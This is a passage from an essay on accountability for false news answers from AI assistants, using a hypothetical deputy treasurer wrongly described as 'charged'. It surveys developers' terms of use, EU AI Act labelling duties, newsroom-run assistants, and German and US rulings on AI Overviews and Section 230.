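### What the companies tell their users

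Developers make this point more bluntly in their own documents than the scholars do. In its *Terms of Use* (2026), effective from 1 January for users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, OpenAI tells people not to rely on output as a "sole source of truth" and requires them to check it before using or sharing it. They use it at their "sole risk", and OpenAI warns that it may give them incorrect output that "does not represent OpenAI's views". For years, OpenAI has also displayed a warning under ChatGPT's text box that the assistant can make mistakes and that people should check important information.

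OpenAI also bars users from relying on what ChatGPT tells them about a person when they make a decision with legal or material consequences for that person, such as whether to hire them or rent them a home. A landlord who turned the deputy treasurer away because of the word "charged" would be breaking his agreement with OpenAI. The rule is sensible, but she would probably never find out why he refused, and she isn't a party to the agreement.

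Google's US terms, effective from 30 July (Google, 2026), make no warranties about its services, "including their accuracy". Its undated help page, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, says more directly that overviews "can and will make mistakes" and that people should always check important information in more than one place and click the links. The warnings on the results page have been less consistent. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (2025) reported on 21 November that Google was testing a large notice reading "Double-check important information", after a much smaller one in April. Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reported the Guardian's finding that Google showed no such warning when it first presented people with medical advice.

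Microsoft (2025) went furthest, in terms effective from 24 October 2025 that described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", told people to use it at their own risk, and said Microsoft couldn't promise that Copilot's responses wouldn't defame anyone. ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* reports that Microsoft later confirmed the entertainment line needed updating. Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*, a collection of its past terms, has almost the same words from when people joined a waiting list to use the Bing chatbot, so the line was hardly a slip. The collection also includes the October 2025 terms, so a newer version has probably replaced them.

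Anthropic likewise tells users of its services not to rely on outputs "without independently confirming their accuracy".

When one company makes the model and another, the operator, runs the product, the contracts pass responsibility from the first to the second. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, a business customer is "solely responsible" for evaluating output. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, for companies that build on its Gemini models, include a warning that the content may be inaccurate and "doesn't represent Google's views". The operator can put a similar clause in its own terms, which leaves the reader to check the answer.

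Google also told consumers this in its *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023), but it retired those terms for consumers in May 2024. In its current general terms, Google divides content into the user's, Google's, and other people's, and says that the views in other people's content are their own. An AI Overview about the deputy treasurer doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. Neither the resident nor the paper wrote it, and Google doesn't mention such answers among its examples of its own content.

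These documents are all agreements between a company and its users, and they may well limit what the resident could claim if he relied on a bad answer. But the deputy treasurer never agreed to them, and a contract between two other parties can't normally take away her right to complain about what one of them was told.

### "A tech company, not a media company"

Social media companies made the same case for years. Tarleton Gillespie, a communication scholar, showed in *The Politics of "Platforms"* (2010) how the word "platform" let YouTube sound open to users, attractive to advertisers and neutral to lawmakers. Mark Zuckerberg told students in Rome in August 2016 that Facebook was "a tech company, not a media company", explaining that media companies have people who produce and edit content.

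Philip Napoli and Robyn Caplan argued against this position in *Why Media Companies Insist They're Not Media Companies, Why They're Wrong, and Why It Matters* (2017). They found that technology companies repeatedly made three arguments: they didn't produce the content, they were computer scientists, and no human editors intervened. Napoli and Caplan answered that cable and satellite operators had distributed other people's programmes for decades and still counted as media companies, and that those industries had depended on engineers too. They also argued that the people who design a ranking algorithm build their own priorities into it, even if nobody changes the results afterwards. Finally, they noted that Facebook and Google sold their audience's attention to advertisers, much as newspapers and broadcasters did.

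At a Senate hearing in April 2018, Zuckerberg conceded that Facebook was responsible for the content on its service but repeated that it didn't produce it. That is mostly true of a social network, where users write the posts and the company decides how many people see them. An AI developer can still say that its staff are engineers and that no editor intervenes, but it can't say that it didn't produce the content, because its own system produced the sentence about the deputy treasurer.

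### Claiming an editor's rights

Technology companies have also told courts that they do make editorial choices. Google commissioned a paper from Eugene Volokh and Donald Falk, *First Amendment Protection for Search Engine Search Results* (2012), which compared a search engine's ranking decisions to a newspaper's decisions about what to print. In 2018, a few months after Zuckerberg's hearing, Facebook's lawyers invoked a publisher's discretion as part of their defense against an app developer in a California court.

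The argument reached the US Supreme Court in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws restricting when large social media companies could remove or demote posts, and NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, challenged both. The Court sent the cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws might cover. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, wrote that the First Amendment protects the expressive choices a company makes when it selects and orders other people's posts in a feed such as Facebook's. She relied heavily on *Tornillo*, the case about the right of reply in newspapers.

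Critics accuse companies of claiming a newspaper's freedom without accepting its responsibility. Judge Andrew Oldham used this inconsistency against the companies in 2022, when his appeals court upheld the Texas law. He reasoned that if Congress says platforms aren't the publishers of users' posts, they can hardly claim that hosting those posts is their own speech.

The usual reply is that these are two different legal questions: whether the First Amendment lets the government dictate what a company carries, and who pays when something it carries is unlawful. Newspapers and booksellers both have a constitutional right to choose what they carry, but their liability differs. A newspaper is liable for what it prints. American law doesn't treat a bookseller as the author of a libel in a book she hasn't read, and she usually becomes liable only once she knows about it.

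This seems logically right, and it refutes the charge that the companies are simply contradicting themselves. But not every court accepts it. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, weeks after *Moody*, a federal appeals court reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, they weren't covered by a law protecting it from liability for other people's content.

The reply also works much better for the bookseller than for an AI developer, because she can truthfully say that she chose the book and somebody else wrote it. A developer that claimed editorial discretion over the wording of a news answer would be claiming the words it wanted to disown. It is also unsettled whether the developer has that discretion. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in a separate opinion in *Moody*, doubted that the First Amendment would necessarily protect a company that let an AI model decide which posts were hateful.

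### A list of links and a composed answer

Ten years ago, the resident would have typed his question into a search engine and seen the paper's headline, "Police question deputy treasurer over missing funds", with a line or two from the story underneath. The search engine would have ranked the story first, but the paper would have written every word about the deputy treasurer. If the headline had been wrong, she could have phoned the paper to get it corrected, and the search engine would have shown the new version within a day or so.

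With a list like that, the developer can reasonably say that no employee wrote the words, because someone else did and she can find them. Applied to the composed answer, the same argument would mean that the sentence has no author. The argument is still relevant to blame, because nobody at the developer meant to smear her, and it would be unfair to treat the company like an editor who knowingly printed something false. But she mainly wants the sentence corrected, and nobody's intent matters for that.

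The argument from scale is stronger, since 52,000 checkers are no more practical for answers than for web pages. But a search engine handles billions of pages that other people wrote, while a developer creates its own volume by offering to answer everything. Scale also only makes it impractical for people to read every answer in advance. Software could still compare any sentence linking a named person to a crime with its source passage before showing the answer, and block "charged" if the passage has only "questioned". This check would miss some errors and block some true sentences. People could also still read complaints about individual answers.

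The links work as their defenders claim when the newspaper made the mistake, because they take the reader to the editor who can fix it, but that editor has nothing to fix when the assistant made it. Microsoft (2026), in a note on Copilot dated 18 August, says that users can follow the links to "evaluate the reliability of the website", but the same note concedes that, even with high-authority sources, Copilot's responses "might misrepresent that content". So the resident could see a link to a newspaper he has trusted for years and believe the false sentence more readily. To notice the error, he would have to read the article and compare its wording with the assistant's.

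Google's help page makes it harder to argue that checking is the reader's job. It says AI Overviews can "take the work out of searching", but then asks people to check important information in several places, which is most of the work of searching. It also says that people can't turn the overviews off, although they can choose a filter that shows only web links after each search. Someone who never asked for an AI answer has a decent excuse for not checking it. A landlord or employer about to act on an answer saying that someone was "charged" has much less of an excuse, and should open the article first.

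The worry about refusals is the strongest argument for this view. A search engine can list the paper's story without vouching for it, whereas a developer that composes an answer vouches for a new sentence every time, so strict liability would give it more reason to avoid names altogether. That is a good argument against holding developers liable for every error regardless of the care they took, but not against correcting an error after someone has pointed it out. A few more refusals also seem acceptable, since the assistants in the EBU and BBC study rarely declined a question and often got the answer badly wrong.

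An assistant that declines to compose an answer can still show links. In 2024 Google said that it would not show AI Overviews for "hard news topics, where freshness and factuality are important", according to AARP's *Can I Trust Google's AI Search Results?*, and people who searched for those topics would still have had a page of links. An assistant could do the same whenever a question concerns a named person and a crime, and show the local paper's headline unchanged. The small outlet would stay visible, the deputy treasurer would know whom to call, and the developer really would be an intermediary. This would work less well on a voice assistant, which has no page for the links.

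## The case for dividing responsibility or giving it to an outside body

Developers are unlikely to stop composing answers, so someone has to be responsible for the sentence about the deputy treasurer, but it needn't be a developer acting as editor. Responsibility could depend on who introduced the error, or a newspaper or broadcaster could run the assistant and put its own editor in charge. Governments could also regulate the assistant as a product, as they do with cars and kettles, and let an outside body handle complaints.

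### Whoever introduced the error answers for it

Under the simplest version of this rule, a news organisation is responsible for what it reported and a developer for anything its system changed or invented. The local paper reported that police had questioned the deputy treasurer, and the assistant changed "questioned" to "charged", so the developer has to correct it. If the paper had printed "charged" and the assistant had repeated it, the paper would be responsible for the accusation.

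The rule gives the duty to the people who can prevent the same mistake from happening again. An editor can insist on a second call to the police station before anyone writes "charged". Engineers can test how often their model confuses a police interview with a charge, and adjust the model. Neither can do much about the other's mistakes, and a newspaper that reported the story correctly shouldn't have to apologise for a sentence it never published.

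The broadcasters behind the 2025 study of AI assistants hold something close to this view, since they accept responsibility for their own errors and want developers to do the same. The EU's AI Act also divides duties by role. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a provider, which offers an AI system under its own name, must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. A deployer, which uses a system under its own authority, must label some of what it publishes, and one company can be both provider and deployer.

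The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), a draft that officials prepared for member governments, divides the process more finely. It separates training the base model, turning it into a tool that follows instructions, and designing the product people use, and describes different risks at each stage. The Commission and the Council of Europe were writing about labels and free expression, so neither settles who is accountable for a false news answer, but the same reasoning would apply.

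Responsibility is harder to assign when the paper makes the mistake and then corrects it. Suppose the paper publishes "charged" on Tuesday evening. At eight on Wednesday morning the resident asks the assistant, which retrieves the story and repeats the accusation. At ten the police ring the editor, who changes the word to "questioned" and adds a correction. At three in the afternoon a second resident asks, and the assistant answers "charged" from a copy of the story it stored the night before.

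The newspaper is to blame for what the first resident read. By the time the second one asked, the paper had corrected its story five hours earlier, but the developer, or the company that runs its search index, was still using the old copy. No index updates instantly, so it seems fair to allow some time and hold the developer responsible after that. A day might be reasonable for a story about a bus shelter, but it is much too long for one that accuses somebody of a crime.

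The newspaper also shares responsibility for getting corrections to the assistant. If the editor puts a correction at the foot of the article, the software may retrieve only the opening paragraphs and miss it. If the newspaper blocks the assistant's bot before it fetches the corrected version, the developer can't get that version and should stop using the old one.

The first resident still believes that police charged her. The paper made the error but doesn't know that he asked. The developer, which repeated the error in good faith, may be the only company with a record of his question. A rule based purely on fault would therefore leave him uninformed. When a news agency corrects a report, the newspapers that ran it are supposed to print the correction, even though the mistake wasn't theirs. Developers could have the same duty.

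The biggest danger in dividing responsibility is that nobody ends up responsible. The developer may blame the company that runs the index, and that company may blame a website that rewrote the newspaper's story and gives no contact details.

Researchers can sometimes trace an error by comparing the answer with the article it cites. Karlstad University's *Ny studie visar hur AI-sökmotorer förändrar tillgången till politiknyheter över språkgränserna* describes a study of Copilot in which a fifth of the references to established news media contained factual errors because the system had misrepresented the matter. But this comparison can't always show how an error arose, and the company that holds the logs is one of the parties that may have caused it.

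The company whose brand is on the assistant could take the complaint and correct the answer before looking for someone else to pay. Shops already handle faulty goods this way. Someone who buys a faulty kettle can return it without proving whether the thermostat or the plug failed, and the shop can argue with the manufacturer later.

The AI Act divides responsibility in a somewhat similar way. If a company retrains another firm's system and offers it under its own name, the European Commission considers that company the provider of the new system, but the original provider stays responsible for the old one. Under a rule like that, a longer chain of companies gives her more of them to hold responsible. I would be much less comfortable with dividing responsibility if she had to work out which company was responsible for what before anyone corrected the sentence.

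### A news organisation runs the assistant

If a broadcaster or newspaper runs the assistant, a user already knows whom to contact. Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public radio broadcaster, launched an assistant called Nyhetssök ("news search") in February 2025, according to the EBU (2025). It uses EBU Neo, a chatbot that the EBU developed for its members. Its archive starts in October 2020 and adds new stories in real time, according to the EBU's *Ask away* (2025). Answers come only from the broadcaster's own journalism. Sveriges Radio doesn't let AI companies scrape its content, which it says is "to maintain editorial control and ensure reliability".

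In *EBU Neo*, Sébastien Noir describes how the software answers a question. It checks whether the question is appropriate and about news, and identifies any time period it refers to. It then searches the articles for matching words and similar meanings, and grades and ranks the results. A language model writes a reply from the top-ranked articles, with links. According to JournalismAI's *Beyond blue links*, the engineers force the model to take its answer from those articles and not from what it learned in training.

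This is mostly the same technique that ChatGPT or Copilot uses, but the editor controls what the software can retrieve, so it can't retrieve a botched rewrite from another website. When the editor corrects an article, later answers can draw on the corrected version without the editor having to ask another company. The model might still change "questioned" to "charged", but the deputy treasurer would be complaining to people who also have the reporter's notes.

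Noir reports that people asked Nyhetssök almost 10,000 questions in one month, and that half of the responses got four or five stars. That is encouraging for a first attempt, although someone who doesn't know the facts can give five stars to a false answer. SwissInfo and the Latvian broadcaster LSM also have versions of Neo on their websites.

Axios (2025) reported that American publishers are trying something similar, partly to win readers back from ChatGPT and Gemini. The Washington Post extended its chatbot, Ask The Post, to all its articles, and the Post's technology arm, Arc XP, planned to supply the chatbot to other outlets that use Arc XP's publishing software, according to Straight Arrow News' *News publishers hope to beat AI chatbots at their own game*. A small paper that could not build its own assistant might therefore be able to rent one.

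It is less clear who edits the answers. The EBU writes that Nyhetssök's answers comply with Sveriges Radio's editorial standards, but doesn't explain who handles a complaint about a false one. Swedish constitutional law puts a responsible editor in charge of information that a news organisation supplies from a database only it can change. That description easily covers stored articles, but it is harder to say whether it covers a sentence that a model has just generated from them.

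### Editorial responsibility in the AI Act

In Article 50(4) of the AI Act, the EU has tried to define what an editor must do with AI text. A deployer that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or altered it. This duty does not apply if two conditions are met: a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

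The article has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. A late amendment gives providers of existing systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output, but it doesn't postpone this labelling duty.

The European Commission's guidelines, published on 20 July, aren't binding but set a fairly demanding test. The reviewer must check the facts, and an editor must have the power to approve, alter or reject the substance of the text. A spell-check, an automated review or simply having an editorial policy isn't enough. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the publisher loses the exemption. The Commission also wants the public to be able to find the identity and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, although these can appear in a website's terms and conditions.

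In one of the Commission's examples, a newspaper puts an AI summary of its own article about a town council decision on its website. It must label the summary unless an editor has checked it. The Commission says this requirement doesn't cover a chatbot's news summary that only the user who asked for it can see, because text counts as published only if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it. This seems to exclude both the resident's answer and Nyhetssök's replies to individual users. An answer that a company generates once and shows to thousands of people might be covered.

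Even if Article 50(4) covered Nyhetssök, Sveriges Radio probably couldn't use the exemption, because nobody reads each reply before the user does. The exemption also only removes the duty to label the text, and Article 50(4) doesn't oblige anyone to correct a false sentence.

So a newsroom that runs an assistant has an editor who controls the archive and the instructions but can't vet each sentence in advance. That is still much better for the deputy treasurer than a feedback button, though it doesn't guarantee good answers. ChatEurope, an EU-funded chatbot from a consortium of 15 partners that includes Agence France-Presse and DW, drew criticism for "outdated and incorrect answers" shortly after its launch in 2025. DW's *ChatEurope* concedes that the tool "under-delivered at first" and argues that it has since become much better. With 15 partners, it also isn't obvious whose editor the deputy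 treasurer should phone. The same problem would arise with the shared Neo that Noir envisages, according to JournalismAI, in which a Swede who asks about Oktoberfest could get an answer from a German broadcaster's articles.

A more basic objection is that the resident used a general assistant, not the paper's, and that assistant will also help him with tasks like filing his tax return and planning dinner. An assistant confined to one newsroom's archive can't tell him about stories that newsroom missed, or about the newsroom's own failings if its editor chooses not to cover them. News organisations can offer a better-edited alternative, but they can't take responsibility for answers from assistants they don't run.

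### Treating the assistant as a product

Some people would regulate AI assistants the way safety regulators handle kettles, by setting a standard, testing a sample, and ordering a recall if too many are dangerous. A regulator would measure how often an assistant gets the news wrong and make the developer improve it. Supporters of this approach don't much mind whether anyone counts as the editor. It suits assistants because nobody reads their answers in advance, and no one would need to establish what an engineer intended or which company introduced a particular error.

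The AI Act already gives outside bodies part of this role. National product authorities help enforce Article 50, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them, according to the European Commission. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. But those penalties are for breaking the transparency rules, so a developer that correctly labelled a false sentence could still owe the deputy treasurer nothing under Article 50.

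Product liability, which lets injured people claim compensation for defective goods, has mostly not covered false information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who had a toxic reaction after following a health tip in an Austrian newspaper. The columnist had advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, but meant minutes. The court ruled that the bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

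The EU has since extended its liability rules to software, for products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The new rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not damage to reputation. In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would class AI systems as products and let people sue over harm those systems cause.

The comparison with kettles is limited because everybody can agree that a kettle shouldn't catch fire, but people disagree about whether a summary of a strike or a war is fair. A regulator can count factual errors, such as saying that someone was charged when they were only questioned, without much argument. If it also counts missing context or slanted wording, its safety standard will depend on a view about how to report the news.

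### A regulator, an auditor or an oversight board

In *From Crisis to Renewal*, Böswald, Powell and Calnan (2025) call for regulation that holds AI companies accountable for the quality of the news content they generate, starting with competition law. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can impose conduct requirements on a dominant firm, and was considering some for Google that would explicitly cover AI Overviews. Their package includes fair ranking and attribution, limits on unauthorised use of articles, and possibly payment. They also propose "nutrition labels" for AI-generated content. Competition law may be the quickest tool available, but it mainly protects publishers from Google, rather than people like the deputy treasurer.

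In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos urge AI companies to consider creating bodies like the Oversight Board, on which they both serve. Meta set up the Board as an independent body to review its decisions about posts on its platforms. The bodies they propose would have irrevocable funding and members whom a company could remove only for cause. They would publish reasoned decisions, some of them binding, and the company would have to respond publicly even to advice. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of its more than 300 recommendations, wholly or in part.

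Yoshino and Lemos were thinking of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, not errors in the news, but a board with those powers could order a developer to stop its assistant repeating "charged" and to tell the resident. She might wait a long time, though. The Oversight Board has issued just over 200 decisions since its first in 2021, so it works more like a supreme court than an ombudsman, and someone would still have to handle ordinary complaints.

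The Oversight Board has also tried something like an auditor's job. Its July 2026 report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech*, tested ten models, including some from companies other than Meta, and found that leading models were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict speech. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* points out that the Board has no formal way to influence those other companies, that none of them has publicly shown interest in working with it, and that it relies on Meta for money. An auditor of news answers would have the same trouble unless a law or contract required developers to open their systems and respond to the findings.

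| Outside body | Powers | What the deputy treasurer could get |
|---|---|---|
| Product authorities under Article 50 | Act on complaints; fine companies for breaking transparency rules | Nothing for a false sentence with a proper label |
| Competition authority, as Böswald and colleagues propose | Set rules on ranking, attribution and possibly payment | Perhaps a clearer link to the paper |
| Board on the model of Yoshino and Lemos | Binding decisions; recommendations that need a public response | An order to correct the answer, if the board took her case |
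| Independent auditor | Test assistants and publish results; any further power would need a law or contract | Fewer errors about other people in future |

The obvious worry about a state regulator is that officials would be judging the news. *Revealed*, a report by the think tank IPPR, reported that ChatGPT drew more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC, and argued that government needs to shape AI's effect on news. A regulator that acted on this finding would have to decide how much an assistant may draw on GB News. Ministers who disliked GB News or the BBC would have a stake in that decision.

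In the Oversight Board's research, models often cited local laws when they refused to criticise a government, even though the researchers sent their requests from Australia, where those laws don't apply. Paolo Carozza, one of the Board's chairs, told Engadget that this looked like "extended censorship by proxy". The Council of Europe also warns that badly designed filters can, at worst, become censorship. A government with the power to declare a news answer false would have a more direct way to censor it.

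This is a good reason to limit what a state regulator may decide, but not to do without one. The regulator could require every developer to give people an address for complaints, answer them within a fixed time, and publish its error rates. It would not rule on whether an account of a war was fair. A court or a body independent of government could hear the remaining disputes. The deputy treasurer's complaint shouldn't be one of them, since a phone call to the police would settle it.

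### Four questions behind the disagreement

The choice among these positions depends on four questions. One is whose statement the answer is. If the sentence about the deputy treasurer is the developer's own statement, the developer can't defend itself by saying it only passes on other people's words.

People also disagree about where errors arise and whom readers blame. If assistants introduce most of the errors but readers blame the cited newspaper, it loses their trust over mistakes it didn't make and can't correct.

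The need for an outside board also depends on whether complaints to the developer work. A person harmed by a false answer would have much less need of a board if the developer reliably corrected such answers within a day of hearing from her.

The last question is whether written rules for a model can do an editor's work. If a model reliably followed its developer's instruction never to change "questioned" to "charged", it would matter less that nobody reads its answers before users do.

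## Whose statement the answer is: what courts have decided

If the deputy treasurer sued over the word "charged", a judge would first ask whether the developer had made that statement or only passed on somebody else's, which would carry an intermediary's lighter liability. The local paper reported that police had questioned her, and no page the assistant found reported a charge, although the link to the paper makes the developer look like an intermediary.

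German courts have dealt with this question in the most detail. American courts have mostly managed to avoid it.

### The Munich judgment of May 2026

On 20 January 2026 someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publishing house's online shop, together with *Betrugsmasche*, a German word for a scam. Google's autocomplete suggested that second word to people who typed the shop's name. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed supposed signs of the scam, including subscription traps, demands for money that customers had already paid and frequent changes of name, and ended with advice on what to do. A search six days later produced a similar text, with an added claim about bills for phone calls that never took place. Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about a different company and didn't mention the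 publishing house.

The publishing house and one of its subsidiaries complained to Google but kept finding similar text, so they asked for an injunction. In case 26 O 869/26, Munich Regional Court I (2026) had to decide whether Google was a direct or an indirect interferer under German law. A direct interferer violates someone's rights by its own conduct, while an indirect interferer only contributes to somebody else's violation. Courts had treated search engines as indirect interferers, which had to act only when somebody reported an obvious violation. Google wanted the same treatment for its overviews. On 28 May the judges refused, because they considered the overviews Google's own statements. They ordered Google to stop making most of the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

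One reason was that the overview presented the results in its own words and structure. It began with "Yes", which a list of links doesn't do, and none of the cited pages had its headings or its advice for victims. Google had introduced the system, and the judges reasoned that nobody else could influence how it worked.

The judges gave more weight to what the system had made up. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies in the overview or claimed that they kept changing their names, so Google couldn't be passing on someone else's statement.

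The judges also considered that, if Google won, the publishers would have no adequate way to stop the false claim. The publishers couldn't sue the law firm, which had written nothing about them. And if Google had to remove only obvious violations, it could leave up any false claim that took some work to disprove.

The deputy treasurer would have the same problem. She can't sue the local paper over "charged", because the paper never printed that word. The invented claim in her case is as clear as the one in Munich. The argument from wording would help her less, because a one-sentence answer that closely follows a newspaper story has much less structure of its own than an overview with headings and advice.

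### Why the rules for search results didn't apply

Google relied on two judgments of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 that court ruled that a search engine needn't check pages before listing them. It reasoned that people need search engines to find their way around the internet, and that the operator has no dealings with the people who write the pages, so it can't easily investigate what they wrote.

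The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to an overview. A list of links already lets people find their way around, so an overview is a convenience. Google can also check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing the text with the pages it came from.

The other judgment, from 2013, concerned Google's autocomplete, which had suggested "Scientology" and "fraud" next to a businessman's name. The Federal Court of Justice decided that the suggestions were Google's own content but that Google generally had to act only once it knew about a violation. The Munich judges replied that an overview goes much further than a suggested search because it answers a question that a suggestion would at most raise.

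The court said it might be enough for Google to check a statement only after somebody has complained about it, but it didn't have to decide this because the publishers had complained. It wouldn't limit the duty to obvious violations, since Google has the sources and can check. A developer could therefore read the judgment as requiring a proper check after each complaint, but not requiring anybody to read answers in advance.

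At the hearing Google also argued that people know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges accepted that people can follow them, but didn't think this removed Google's liability. German courts already protect people against a false headline even if the article inside the newspaper corrects it, because many readers see only the front page. They treat self-contained teasers on websites the same way. The overview made sense by itself, and nothing in it suggested it might be unreliable. The judges added that it would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

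A developer that puts a large warning above every answer could try to argue that its case differs from this one. Google still makes its argument about links, repeating in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) that people can "dig deeper and verify".

### The claims that failed, and the status of opinions

The publishing house asked the judges to ban ten claims, and they banned eight. One of the two they didn't ban was that the publishing house worked with a certain debt collection agency. In Germany, someone who makes a seriously damaging factual claim has to prove it true. The judges didn't think working with a debt collector was damaging enough for that rule to apply, so the publishing house had to prove the claim false, and it hadn't. The other claim they didn't ban was that the publishing house sold subscriptions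 unethically. Neither overview stated this. Readers might have inferred it, but a court can ban an implied claim only if it is factual and readers can hardly avoid inferring it.

The judges treated the phrase about dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law protects generously even when no reasons are given for it. Google still lost, because this opinion rested on a false connection with other companies. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, reasoning that an algorithm had produced the opinion and that it expressed nobody's conviction. Google could be liable as a speaker without receiving a speaker's full protection because its liability came from controlling the system, while free speech mainly protects people who want to say something.

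Google had also produced bad customer reviews to show that some of the claims had a basis. The judges replied that complaints from unknown reviewers don't prove anything, and that Google had adopted the claims by rewording them. If the local paper had wrongly printed "charged" and an assistant had paraphrased it, the developer might also be liable under this reasoning, whereas a rule based on who introduced the error would hold only the paper responsible.

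### The appeal, and other German rulings

The Munich judgment is preliminary relief, a fast order for cases that can't wait for a full trial. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal and described the case as one about "specific and narrow errors", according to *Google to challenge German ruling*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Google and the publishers settled before any appeal court ruled, according to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*. Xataka's *Alemania pone en aprietos el Modo IA de Google* adds that neither side would say why the case ended or whether anyone had paid. Without an appeal ruling, other German courts are free to disagree with Munich, and one does.

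In the earliest of these rulings, on 10 September 2025, the Frankfurt Regional Court dismissed a case (2-06 O 271/25) that plastic surgeons had brought against Google under competition law over an overview about medical procedures. According to PPC Land, a trade site about online advertising, the judges accepted that a false overview could in principle unlawfully obstruct someone's business, but found that this one wasn't false when read as a whole. The Munich court emphasised readers who don't look beyond the overview. The two courts didn't necessarily disagree, though, because the context that the Frankfurt court relied on was in the overview itself and not behind a link.

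Later that month, Hamburg's regional court issued two injunctions. One concerned a false claim generated by the chatbot Grok about the campaign group Campact's funding. The other (324 O 404/25) concerned an AI Overview that contained invented, harsh customer criticism of a company, for which Google could show no solid source. etailment's *Google-KI-Übersicht* (2026) reports that the Hamburg judges attributed the overview directly to Google but didn't make Google liable for every error. Google had to act once the company had shown that the claim was false. The Munich judges left open a very similar possibility eight months later.

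The case most like the deputy treasurer's came from Aachen on 24 September 2026. A doctor had left his post as a chief physician and professor of neuroradiology that summer. When people searched for the reason, Google's AI Mode, its conversational search feature, generated an account in which he had harassed his secretary on a business trip and received a suspended sentence for sexual assault. The events were real but involved another former member of the clinic's senior staff, according to Xataka, and the linked news articles never named the doctor. The Aachen judges adopted the Munich court's reasoning and ordered Google to stop spreading the story. Because the case was urgent, they issued the order without hearing Google, which can still challenge it.

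Each fact in that story was true of somebody, and the news organisations had reported it correctly. An assistant would make the same error if it confused the deputy treasurer with a treasurer two counties away. The newspapers couldn't have prevented that error, except perhaps by naming the other man.

The regional court LG Berlin II (2026) disagreed four days after the Munich judgment, in a trademark case about *Duftzwillinge*, or "scent twins", which are cheap imitations of well-known perfumes. Google's overviews and AI Mode listed imitations of particular brands and linked to their sellers. EU trademark law bans a company from using another's brand in its own commercial communication, and the judges ruled that Google hadn't done so. They wrote that an ordinary attentive user understands that an overview is only a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to create content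 of its own. They also thought that Google didn't steer the content, which depended on what other people had published.

Trademark law applies a different test from defamation law, and as Search Engine Journal points out, the Berlin texts accurately repeated what other websites claimed. But the Berlin judges also ruled on whether Google had adopted the texts as its own, and they reached the opposite conclusion from the Munich court. Their reasoning seems plausible for a faithful summary, although a company that chooses the model and writes its instructions clearly has some influence over the content. The reasoning fails for "charged", because nobody else had published that.

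In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Giovanni Vetrugno argues that the German rulings are converging on liability even though they rely on different laws. He doesn't discuss Berlin, but he points to a case that may settle part of the matter. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm ruled on it in May 2026 under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

### Section 230 and the test of who created the content

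An American court would start with the wording of Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. The law bars treating the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider", which it defines as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. The protection therefore depends on whether the content came entirely from somebody else.

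Judges have applied Section 230 generously to search engines. Colin O'Kroley found that a Google result placed the words "indecency with a child" directly before his name, though he had never faced such a charge. Google's software had taken an extract from a legal digest that ran across two entries, and the words belonged to the case before his. The extract was very misleading, but every word in it came from the digest. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected Google, even though Google had kept the result up after he complained.

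A company loses the protection if it helps make the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), another appeals court gave the example of a website operator who removes the word "not" from a message saying that a named person "did not steal the artwork". This makes an innocent sentence libelous, so the operator can be held liable for it. Changing "questioned" to "charged" is almost the same edit, except that software made it and nobody intended it.

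Senator Ron Wyden and former congressman Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said they don't think it covers generative AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, remarking that AI can generate poetry and polemics, which goes beyond picking or digesting existing content. His remark was not a ruling, and scholars such as Bambauer and Surdeanu have argued for protection in many cases. Their argument seems much stronger when an assistant closely quotes a newspaper's mistake than when it makes a new one.

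Through the end of 2025, no American court had directly ruled on whether Section 230 covers text that a company's own model generates. A suit against Meta over scam advertisements came fairly close. The advertisements used the likeness of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate, and in 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss his suit. Other people had placed the advertisements, but Meta's software might have helped to assemble them, and the judge wanted evidence on that before deciding whether Section 230 applied.

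### The American defamation cases

The first American ruling in a defamation case over a chatbot's text didn't address the issue, because OpenAI didn't rely on Section 230. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and gave it a link. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open links, then generated a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl realised within a couple of hours that the summary was wrong and never published it.

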